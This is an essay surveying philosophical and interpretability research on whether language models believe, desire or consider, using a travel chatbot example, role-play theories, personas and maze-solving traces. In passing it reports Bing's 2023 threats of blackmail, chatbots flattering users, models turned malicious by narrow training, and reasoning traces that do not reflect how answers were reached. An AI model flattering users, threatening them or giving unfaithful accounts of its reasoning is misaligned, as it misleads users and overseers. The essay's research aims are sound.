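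which is highest when $x = p$. At 70 per cent confidence, she can expect 79 cents for reporting 0.7 and 70 cents for claiming to be certain. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter all of its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output. They accept that many theories of belief require no such tag.

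### Four standards for a belief

"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four standards for calling a state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on sentences about cities and finds a direction in the model's activations that separates the true sentences from the false ones. The probe converts a sentence's position along that direction into a probability that the model treats the sentence as true.

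| Sentence | Actually | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 0.95 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | 0.05 |
| Paris is not in France | false | 0.90 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | 0.10 |
| Seven is greater than two | true | 0.52 |
| Seven is less than two | false | 0.51 |

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. True beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Otherwise there is little point in ascribing them. The direction in the table gets the plain sentences about Paris right and the negated ones wrong. It seems to track whether a city and a country belong together, which matches truth only in sentences without "not". Real probes have failed in a similar way. Herrmann and Levinstein report that accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent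 once the set included negations. Other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to check online, are harder to separate from truth, because researchers can test only on settled questions, where the true answers usually have those properties too.

Coherence requires the readings to be roughly consistent, to stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and to extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". In the table, "Paris is in France" and its negation get 0.95 and 0.90, though the two should add up to 1. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence is not enough on its own, because a direction that tracked what is true in a consistent novel would also satisfy it.

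Uniformity requires the same state, read in the same way, to track truth across subjects. The direction in the table fails this requirement because it gives almost the same reading for a truth and a falsehood about numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that in real models the direction can differ even between positively and negatively worded sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because researchers want to read beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answer. That makes it the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief itself. A person can have beliefs about both cities and numbers even if her brain stores the two kinds of facts quite differently. Herrmann and Levinstein partly concede this, saying that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

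Use requires the model to rely on the state when computing its output, as a person relies on a belief. A probe's readings can't show this, because the probe may pick up information that the model ignores. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the problem with Othello-GPT. Its activations might have recorded only the list of moves, while the probe learned the rules of Othello in its own training and computed the board from those moves. Researchers ruled that out by altering the activations. To test a truth direction, a researcher could push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and see whether the model gives worse advice about going out in the rain.

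The expected effect of such an edit is clear for subject-verb agreement, but for a belief it depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that aimed to inform would use the same belief very differently from one that aimed to deceive. An edit that only turns the answer "True" into "False" is fairly weak evidence that the state is a belief, since the state might control only that word.

### What makes a state about something

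The standards apply only if an internal state can be about something, such as Paris or umbrellas. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state about something, so Goldstein and Levinstein go through the main theories and argue that language models meet the conditions of each.

Informational accounts say that a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. In Fred Dretske's strict version, a state $s$ carries the information that $q$ only if, given suitable background conditions,

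$$P(q \mid s) = 1$$

Looser versions require only that $s$ make $q$ more probable. Probes test for this kind of connection, and those on Othello-GPT had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. But carrying information isn't enough for belief, since smoke carries information about fire and has no beliefs about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that a match between internal states and the world doesn't prove that a model represents the world, because two models can arrange their states similarly while responding to different properties of the input.

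Fodor's causal account adds that the state must help to produce behaviour, in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Researchers can establish the causal part by editing the state. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network that learned modular addition as evidence of something like reasoning. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new sums. Later in training it learned a general method, which treats numbers as points on a circle, and then lost the memorised answers.

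Other causal accounts require a state to be caused by the thing it represents, which is a problem for a system whose only input about cats is text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause text about cats, and the text causes the activations. They also point out that a barometer represents a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading; a drop in air pressure causes both.

On structural accounts, internal states represent things when the relations among the states correspond to the relations among the things, as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 small grids with labels for north and east, and it could then identify south and west. It also succeeded when they rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched their usual directions. These answers are only indirect evidence about internal structure. Wes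 Gurnee and Max Tegmark provide more direct evidence, since their probes recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone doesn't settle what a state is about. For example, a complete list of distances between cities fits the real map and its mirror image equally well.

On teleological accounts, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and past selection gives it this function. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because such states helped earlier toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights in a similar way, by keeping those that reduce error. Even if training rewards only prediction, a state in Othello-GPT could reduce error by tracking the board, and tracking the board would then be its function. *The Concept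 of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that a state's function also depends on the later parts of the system that use it.

According to the classical teleological account, a model's states represent something only if selection shaped them. If an accident produced an exact copy of the model's weights, the copy would compute the same activations and print the same text, but its states would represent nothing. A researcher would therefore have to know a model's history, as well as its internal states, to tell whether those states represent anything.

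### Why acting is harder to establish

Representing the world isn't enough for belief. A road atlas represents roads accurately but has no beliefs, partly because it has no goals. Goldstein and Levinstein follow Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire together, as dispositions to act. A model with rich internal states might still lack anything that plays the part of desires.

Coding agents are the best evidence that models have such dispositions. They divide a task into parts, write and run code, and revise it when a test fails, often following a plan they wrote. But the user sets the goal, each session starts without memory of the last, and training and prompts push the agent in several directions with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem for this claim may be that a small change in wording can lead to very different behaviour.

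When a model's answers conflict across conversations, one reply, already familiar from interpretationism, is to count each conversation as a separate believer. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that the model may have a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. Suppose the travel chatbot tells a railway enthusiast that the train is faster and tells somebody who hates trains that the coach is. Judged by the answers alone, the claim that it was flattering one of them sounds like an excuse. But a representationalist who has already found the internal state that tracks journey times can check it in both conversations. If it favours the train both times, that supports the flattery explanation. If it changes with the user, the chatbot has no stable belief to conceal. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists than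 for interpretationists because representationalists can use this kind of internal evidence.

In some systems, the candidate states can be read directly. A language agent is a program that stores observations, goals and plans as sentences, which a language model reads and updates. If the travel chatbot keeps the note "User must arrive by noon", an engineer can change "noon" to "six" and see what it recommends. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that language agents have beliefs and desires by Fodor's standards. Fodor thought that minds reason in an inner code, the language of thought. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that this code is English for language agents. They accept that people who expect mental states to be organised as they are in humans may disagree.

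A model can also fail to use a note. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can have belief-states that don't guide their actions, and can fail to apply definitions. It suggests that structured prompts and surrounding software may help by connecting representations the model already has to its behaviour. Researchers have hardly tested this; the evidence about internal states comes from models without these additions.

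### From the mechanism to the attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats a model's mechanism as evidence for which mental words apply to it, whereas deflationists offer the mechanism as a replacement for those words. He builds on a problem that David Lewis set in 1974, in which an interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson had set a similar problem, but his interpreter could use only behaviour as evidence. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a language model, including its weights, activations and training history.

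Chalmers would like to turn these facts into a running log of the system's propositional attitudes, such as believing, desiring or supposing some claim. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgment, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Finding which concepts are active isn't enough to produce such a log, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters as much as the claim, since a system that represents banks often refusing loans to some group may believe that this happens or have the goal of making it happen.

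A researcher also needs a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most such theories. Information principles concern a state's causes, and researchers apply them when they train probes. When researchers edit activations, they apply use principles, which concern a state's effects. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use principles often leave several interpretations open. Philosophers therefore increasingly combine the two.

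Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a fact in a language model so that it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then tested how the model used the new fact. The model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as it should if a belief had changed. But when it had to continue "Rome has a tower called", it didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome could do both, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than that belief.

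Current methods are far from producing the log Chalmers describes. Most require researchers to choose a claim in advance and train or run something for that claim alone, and they cover beliefs far more than goals. Newer probes can detect whether a model has combined "Greg" and "Italy" into "Greg lives in Italy", but only for types of fact researchers chose beforehand. Chalmers counts a thermostat's target temperature as a goal in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind, so an entry in his log need not be a belief or desire in the ordinary sense.

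### Whether the everyday categories fit

In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a draft of May 2026, Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue that this kind of research is too fragile. Researchers list the features of belief, desire and intention, find an internal state that has the features on exactly one list, and name the state accordingly. The result can depend on the concepts they started with. In Othello-GPT, probes that label pieces "black" and "white" give very different results from probes that label them "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a direction that researchers take to represent truth might instead track what experts widely believe.

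Friedman and Duede worry mainly that the same state may fit more than one mental word. A traveller with a flight to catch may plan as if her train will be late, though she thinks it will probably be on time. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this acceptance rather than belief. Like beliefs, accepted claims influence what someone does, extend across subjects and have to be fairly consistent, so a probe can't easily distinguish the two. People tell them apart by watching what happens in different situations, because beliefs respond to evidence and don't vary with context, whereas what someone accepts depends on what is at stake.

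They support their case with research on electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that these signals are mainly for communication and that prey produces narrower ones. When they tested the fish with narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

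A representationalist can accept the lesson about the fish, since observing behaviour led the scientists to an internal mechanism. Friedman and Duede themselves think research on mechanisms is worth pursuing, as long as behaviour guides it, and Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use already tests behaviour too. None of this conflicts with the representationalist claim that the internal state is what makes "believes" true.

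Telling belief from acceptance may even require looking inside the model. Suppose a state in the travel chatbot seems to track whether the train will be late. In one conversation, a researcher mentions that the user will miss a flight if she is delayed, and in another, only that engineering works have been newly announced. The chatbot may recommend an earlier train in both cases, so the recommendation doesn't show whether it expects a delay or is only being careful. The state resembles a belief if it changes with the engineering works but not with the flight, and is closer to acceptance if it changes with both.

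The objection about researchers' concepts is harder to answer fully. In Othello, a black piece is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so researchers can compare turns to tell whether a state represents "black" or "mine". But experts are seldom wrong about sentences that researchers can confidently label true or false. A state could therefore pass every available test for tracking truth and still represent what experts say.

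### What would count for or against a word

For a representationalist, whether a mental word applies depends on whether the model has a state that researchers can find and change, with the effects on behaviour that the word implies. If the chatbot believes that the train takes two hours, changing that state to six should alter the arrival time it gives and make it recommend the four-hour coach to someone in a hurry, however the user words the question. If it wants to save the user money, weakening that state should make it recommend more expensive journeys more often while still quoting the same fares. An edit that changed the fares it quotes would have altered a belief instead. To have decided, the chatbot needs a state that settles the recommendation before the chatbot announces it, and to have considered both options, it needs a state for each that affects the result.

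A successful search for the right internal states is stronger evidence than a failed one. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a model has no state that meets their standards, describing it as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. But a researcher who finds no such state may have looked in the wrong layer or used too simple a probe, or the model may store the information in a form that current methods can't read.

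## The view that the words describe a character or need a new sense

Most people who use a chatbot will never search its activations for a belief, and they will keep saying that it believes things. They may be able to say this without claiming that the machine has beliefs. Someone who says that Macbeth believes the witches is talking about the character, not the actor. Perhaps "the chatbot believes the train is faster" also describes a character, or perhaps "believes" needs a new sense when applied to machines.

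### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chat system as playing a character. The hidden preface first defines the character, but the conversation adds to that description and can override it, so a user can lead the system to play a very different character. In February 2023, users reported that the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine had declared its love for them or threatened blackmail. Rejected lovers and rogue computers are common characters in the kind of text these models learn from.

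Mental words apply to the character a model plays as they do to any other character. Suppose a model's training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the model says that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues say the model is playing someone who tries to tell the truth and believes what a well-informed person believed in 2018. They deny that the model itself literally believes France are the champions.

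They also use role play to distinguish kinds of falsehood. If a system is making something up, its answer will vary when the user regenerates it, whereas a mistake stored in the weights will come back much the same. A system playing a liar may be just as consistent, but it will tell different lies to people who know different things. A crooked car dealer, for instance, will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Someone can therefore use this vocabulary to make testable predictions while denying that the system itself has beliefs.

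### Twenty questions

Unlike an actor, who usually knows which part she is playing, a chat system may not have settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the chatbot agrees to think of an object and confirms that it is a fruit and is red. When the user gives up, the chatbot says it was an apple. The user regenerates that reply, and this time the chatbot says it was a strawberry. If the chatbot had chosen an apple at the start, it would have named an apple both times.

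Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never chose an object. It only gave answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrowed the range of objects it could name at the end. They think the same is true of characters. At any point, the text so far fits many characters, and the system produces a distribution over them without selecting one.

Regenerating a reply is a good test because it starts from the same text and, apart from rounding, the same activations. Only the random draw differs. If $p_i$ is the probability of naming object $i$ at that point, two regenerated replies name the same object with probability

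$$P(\text{same}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Suppose the model names an apple with probability 0.6, a strawberry with probability 0.3 and a cherry with probability 0.1. Two replies would then match 46 per cent of the time, whereas a player who had picked an object would always give the same reply. Matching replies prove less than differing ones, because the earlier answers may leave only one sensible object, or the model may favour apples whenever anyone mentions red fruit.

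The physicist John Wheeler described a version of twenty questions for people, in which the players secretly agree not to choose an object and each only has to give an answer that fits the earlier ones. (*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) makes the same comparison and turns the game into a web application for students.) Wheeler's players have many beliefs, even though none of them has an object in mind. The twenty-questions example therefore refutes the claim that the model was thinking of an apple, but leaves open whether it believes that apples are fruit.

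It also depends on the set-up. Shanahan and colleagues note that the system could write the object in text the user doesn't see. In a game reproduced in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), a model writes that its secret word does not appear anywhere in the conversation, and offers to print a coded version of the word at the start of a new game. A reasoning model could put the word in its reasoning trace, if the software kept the trace for later turns. Regenerated replies would then agree, because the choice would be part of the text.

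### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish asks which beliefs and desires would explain a chatbot's output if it had any. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, uses Dennett's standard because it is generous to machines. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac got married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It went on to say that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a reader called Sally should go there if she wanted to see where her favourite author had married. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these replies without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. (In another trial it said Paris.)

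Frankish is much more reluctant to attribute desires to a chatbot than beliefs, and proposes that it wants only to play "the chat game". Under the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs that it could meet by informing or comforting anyone. But beliefs without any desire would not lead to a reply. Frankish compares the chatbot to a chess computer, which doesn't play for fun or to pass the time, though an opponent can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to play chess. A good move in the chat game is a reply that is cooperative by the standards of human conversation, which means informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear.

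On this account, ChatGPT said "Berdychiv" because that was a good move, and it was not telling Frankish anything. Frankish therefore agrees with Bender and Koller that language models have no intent to communicate, but he still uses the word "believes". He says language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and almost no desires.

Frankish's claim that a chatbot has only the desire to play the chat game is hard to defend as it stands. A chatbot has no more need to play the game than to help travellers, so the desire to play must come from its design and training. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, which could produce a desire to help in the same way. Frankish replies that the extra desire would not improve anyone's predictions, and he may be right about a system that only produces text. He says that people have richer desires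 because what they say fits with many other things they do. But a travel chatbot that can book seats might find out overnight that the user's train is cancelled and move her to an earlier one before she asks. We could predict that from a desire to get her there by noon, but not from a desire to make good conversational moves. So by Frankish's own test, we may have reason to attribute a second desire to a chatbot that can act.

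### True in the fiction

Fictionalists think that "the chatbot believes the train is faster" is true in a fiction that people find useful, but not true of the machine. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is likewise true only in Conan Doyle's stories. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats people's dealings with chatbots as make-believe.

Make-believe can convey facts, which offers a reply to the obvious objection that people learn train times from chatbots but wouldn't look them up in a novel. In an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, someone says that an Italian town is on the arch of the boot. The speaker pretends that Italy is a boot, and the listener learns where the town is. A chatbot's reply could likewise be pretend testimony and still be a reliable guide to train times, just as a thermometer is a reliable guide to temperature although it makes no assertions.

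If Cappelen and Dever are right that users intend such words literally, fictionalism is less convincing as an account of what people mean. It may also be hard to follow as advice. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls mental words "ironic" when the speaker doesn't intend them literally. Someone watching a film can easily maintain this ironic attitude, but developers often design companion chatbots to weaken it through emotional language and a growing relationship. The difficulty of maintaining it is no evidence that the companion has feelings.

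### A new sense or a new word

A speaker who wants to avoid pretence could replace the mental word with a literal description. In Shanahan's example, "ChatGPT thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of" becomes a statement that ChatGPT's weights predispose it to emit one string when prompted with another. The replacement is clumsy, and it misses the wider pattern that Dennett thinks we describe when we attribute beliefs.

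Chalmers keeps the mental words but adds the prefix "quasi-". A system has a quasi-belief that the train is faster if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes this. Quasi-desires are defined the same way. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots are quasi-agents with both. The definition leaves open whether a system with quasi-beliefs also has real ones, and the abstract of a lecture by Chalmers at Lehigh University describes chatbots as "at least" quasi-agents. People have quasi-beliefs too. For an interpretationist, a good enough quasi-belief is a belief, while a representationalist also requires the right internal state. Both can agree that the travel chatbot quasi-believes the train is faster and use that to predict what it will recommend.

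The definition achieves this agreement because it requires very little. Even a thermostat can have quasi-beliefs, so showing that a chatbot has them doesn't establish whether it has real beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers largely sidesteps the interesting problems of what people are interacting with. The complaint is fair if someone offers "quasi-belief" as an answer to those problems, but Chalmers introduced the term so that researchers could discuss other questions first.

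Dennett had already used the word "opinion" for something less than full belief, an attitude to a sentence. For example, someone may be willing to bet that "Quarks have half-integer spin" is true while having only a vague idea of what it means. Frankish thinks a chatbot's beliefs resemble opinions, because they guide only what it says and need little understanding. He adds that people also accept sentences for more serious purposes, such as using them as premises when they reason about what to do.

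Some mental words can be extended to machines more easily than others. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but seldom that submarines swim, because "swim" implies a particular way of moving through water. Shevlin calls mental words "deep" if they depend on how a system does something and "shallow" if they depend mostly on what it does. "Mental imagery" is fairly deep. People who report having no mental images can still work out how an object would look if it were turned round, and psychologists say they do this without imagery, not with another kind of imagery. Shevlin thinks "belief" is shallow enough to apply to very different systems. If "considering" implies a particular process, as "imagery" does, a new sense of the word will be harder to justify.

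### Who or what would have the belief

A belief, or even a quasi-belief, has to belong to something. Chalmers rules out the weights, because they stay the same throughout a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different conversations. A particular computer doesn't fit either, because a company may process one conversation on several machines and many conversations on one machine. An instance, meaning the weights together with one text, is closer to what a user encounters. But some products switch models during a conversation, for example by passing a difficult question to a reasoning model. Chalmers wants to say that the user is still talking to the same thing, so he chooses the thread, which is the series of instances that carry on the conversation in turn.

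Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, favor the instance over the thread as the better candidate for a mind. When a conversation switches to a new model partway through, the new model can't use the old model's keys and values, so it has to read the transcript from the beginning and compute its own. If the old keys and values contained anything like beliefs or plans, the switch would replace them all at once, and not because of any new evidence. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation has two minds in succession, if it has any.

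They also disagree with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks too little connects one step of generation to the next for any lasting subject to exist. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. These links are the cached keys and values, which add no information to the transcript but let each step build on earlier results. That amounts to the continuity of a mind only if some of those results are mental states.

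Beckmann and Butlin then introduce two candidates based on personas, meaning stable characters that recur across conversations. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of an instance in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears, so one "helpful assistant" is present in thousands of conversations at once.

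Their case for taking personas seriously relies partly on work by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three open models answer questions as 275 characters, such as an analyst, a ghost and a bohemian. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each character and looked for the directions in which the characters differed most. Four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, but it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction in all three models ran from teachers and librarians, who resemble the trained assistant, to ghosts and demons. In one long conversation about a model's own experience, its activations drifted away from the assistant end and its replies began to include claims that it was conscious. The claims stopped when the researchers held its activations near the assistant end.

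In a conversation of this kind, Beckmann and Butlin altered only the stored keys and values from the model's own earlier replies, then asked it ten times who it was. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one always called itself a "language model". They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly because the model draws on its own earlier activations as well as on the words.

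### "It changed its mind"

If the travel chatbot recommends the train and later the coach, someone might say "it changed its mind". The table shows whether this would be true on each view, assuming for now that chatbots have minds.

| What led to the new recommendation | Thread | Instance | Instance-persona | Model-persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user said that the train fare had gone up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
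| The product switched to another model | Yes | No | No | No |
| The conversation drew the model into another persona | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Another user asked, in a separate conversation | No | No | No | No, one mind holds both views |

If "it" refers to the weights, the sentence is false every time, because the weights haven't changed.

Applying the words to the thread comes closest to how a user would talk, since she has been dealing with what looks like a single adviser. But "it changed its mind" also suggests that whoever held the first view had a reason to give it up. After a switch of models, the second model may never have favoured the train, and the change may have had nothing to do with what the user said. Someone who wants to know why the advice changed would do better to think in terms of instances.

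A change of persona is harder to classify. Beckmann and Butlin compare it to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", yet most people would say one man survived with a different character. The new persona also has access to everything the model computed under the old one, much as Gage kept his memories. But the assistant and the new persona may want incompatible things, and an observer will predict the replies better by treating them separately. Beckmann and Butlin leave the question open, and mention others who think the right way to count depends on context.

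### What explains the acting

Shevlin considers three frameworks, on which chatbots are mindless machines, mere role-players or minimal cognitive agents. His main objection to the second is that, if nothing in a chatbot has beliefs or intentions, it leaves open why it works so well to treat the chatbot's output as the words of a character who has them. When a human actor plays an angry man, the audience doesn't have to believe that she is angry, but they do believe that she means to portray anger and knows how angry people behave, and this explains why the character makes sense.

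One possible answer is that the people who wrote the training data had beliefs and intentions, and the model recombines what they wrote. Shevlin compares this to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only part of it. The result often makes sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison fits base models, which switch between voices, but not current assistants, which keep to one character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other systems. For example, an assistant can advise a user about a train that was cancelled this morning, although no author in the training data wrote that advice.

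A defender of role play can better reply that not every part needs a player with a mind. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chat system is role play "all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters. Training has produced a mechanism that works out what a given character would say, and it need not want what the character wants, just as a program can predict a weak chess player's blunders without wanting to lose.

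This reply works better for desires than for beliefs. To predict what a well-informed assistant would say about this morning's train, the system has to store the fact that the train is cancelled and use it in successive answers. That is close to what representationalists mean by a belief, whichever character is speaking.

Shevlin reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that role play explains the stranger things models say about themselves. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small vending business, for example, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. But he thinks the information and goals that make such a performance possible may be minimal but real beliefs and desires. He treats belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how widely the system uses it in reasoning and how much emotion goes with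 it. Human beliefs vary in these ways too. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet they don't integrate this conviction with the rest of what they think about the world. His proposal avoids an all-or-nothing verdict, but until somebody says how to measure each dimension, the claim that a model believes something "to some degree" rules out very little.

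### When a part stops being only a part

An actor who plays a murderer doesn't kill anyone, because her own values still limit what she will do. Some of a model's roles are like this. Beckmann and Butlin report that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, while a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not. They also cite a study in which models played historical figures convincingly while the models' internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. Those representations changed more when narrow training, for instance on insecure code, had made a model malicious in general. A model playing Darwin is therefore still the assistant, in a sense that researchers can test.

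It is less clear that there is an actor underneath the assistant character. Oscar Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracks which tasks it prefers. The direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email when the model is the ordinary assistant, but it responds strongly to the phishing email when the model has an evil persona. These preferences change with the persona, whereas an actor's own tastes would stay the same from one part to the next.

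Shanahan and colleagues could take this as support for their view, since it suggests that nobody is playing the character. Beckmann and Butlin can reply that the preferences must then belong to the character itself, which is stable enough to be the subject they are looking for. Both sides can accept the experiments and still disagree about whether a stable character that nobody is playing is a subject or only a character. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and said that their distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down after fine-tuning.

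They also accept that the difference between acting and playing at acting looks "a little moot" once a system can do things in the world. A travel chatbot that is only playing a careful assistant can still charge a real ticket to the user's card. If it chose the 9.15 train because its character believed that the user had to arrive by noon, she has to correct that belief to get a later train, even if the belief is fictional.

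## "Considering": whether written reasoning does what it says

Someone who considers going by coach or by train has both journeys in mind, compares them, and could choose either one depending on the result. If she has already bought a train ticket and reads the coach timetable only to please a friend, she isn't considering the coach. For a chatbot to consider both options, the system has to represent each of them and compare them, and the comparison has to be able to change the recommendation.

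A chatbot can do part of its considering in the text it writes. Once it has written that the coach costs £12 and the train £40, later steps can use both fares, much as a person doing long division uses the figures she has written down. If the chatbot then writes "I considered both options", that sentence is only a report that the comparison took place. The report could be true even if the chatbot compared the fares in its activations and wrote none of the comparison down. It could also be false after a full page of written comparison, if the chatbot ignored that page. Researchers therefore need different experiments to test whether the written steps affect the answer and whether a model describes its own processing accurately.

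### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to stop describing the text a model writes before its answer as reasoning or thinking. They agree that this text improves answers, but deny that readers can rely on it to learn how the model reached an answer or to judge whether the answer is right. Their position is narrower than the title suggests, because they explicitly exempt research on how the text helps the model itself.

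Much of their evidence comes from an earlier study by the same group. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a search algorithm that does something very like considering. A\* keeps a list of the cells it could explore next and gives each cell $n$ a score:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

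Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start, and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell with $g = 3$ and $h = 4$ scores 7, and a cell with $g = 2$ and $h = 7$ scores 9, so A\* explores the first cell before the second. The trace lists these cells and their scores, so a program can check it line by line, which nobody can do reliably for pages of English.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained each model on 500,000 mazes and tested it on 1,000 new ones of the same kind.

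| What came before the solution in training | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a fully valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | no trace |
| The A\* trace for that maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| The A\* trace for a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

On a second kind of maze, with loops and open areas, the model trained on mismatched traces solved 89.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for the model trained on correct traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the correct-trace model's score to 89.1 per cent as well, but the share of its solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

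A trace about another maze can't be a comparison of routes through this one. The model must find the path in its activations, and perhaps the extra tokens help by giving it more positions at which to compute. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of a trace as an addition $A$ to the task prompt $T$ that makes a correct answer more likely:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

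$A$ can satisfy this inequality without making sense to a reader. A sound argument would satisfy it too, so we can't use the inequality to tell which kind of trace a given model writes.

The maze experiments prove that a trace can help without being about the problem, but it is much less clear that traces usually work that way. The models had about 380 million parameters, a vocabulary of 944 tokens and no training on English, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter pretrained model. They also argue that if valid traces produced the correct answers, every correct answer would follow a valid trace. That test is too strict, because a person can make a mistake in one line of a long calculation and still get the right result, and 97.7 per cent is close to perfect for traces that run to thousands of tokens.

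The better evidence comes from harder mazes. A model trained on 50,000 mazes solved 67.8 per cent of new mazes of similar difficulty, and 87.9 per cent of those solutions came after a valid trace. On the hardest set it solved only 16.2 per cent, and nearly half of those solutions came after a trace with at least one invalid step.

### Whether "aha" marks anything

In 2025 the company DeepSeek reported that one of its reasoning models had an "aha moment", when it broke off a solution with "Wait" and started to re-evaluate its steps. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person says "aha" when her internal state suddenly changes, whereas a model has no such state. They say that after the model prints "aha", its next computation differs from the previous one only because the context contains one more token.

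They are right about the context, but the activations are still an internal state, even though the weights and the text determine them. The activations can also change sharply from one position to the next. Suppose a model writes "7 × 8 = 54". It computes activations for "54" only after the software has selected that token, and those activations may encode that something is wrong and make "wait" likely. The word "wait" would then be a sign of a change that had already happened. Kou and colleagues' experiment supports this, since an added arithmetic error made "wait" much more likely.

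There is also direct evidence that later steps use more than the words. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers steered the open model Qwen-32B only while it computed the keys and values for the first turn of a conversation. They then stopped steering and asked whether the model had detected an injected concept. The steering left a detectable signal in its later answers, though sometimes only in the probabilities of the answers and not in the sampled text. In ordinary use nobody alters the cached keys and values, so the words still determine them, but the model does carry forward more than its text.

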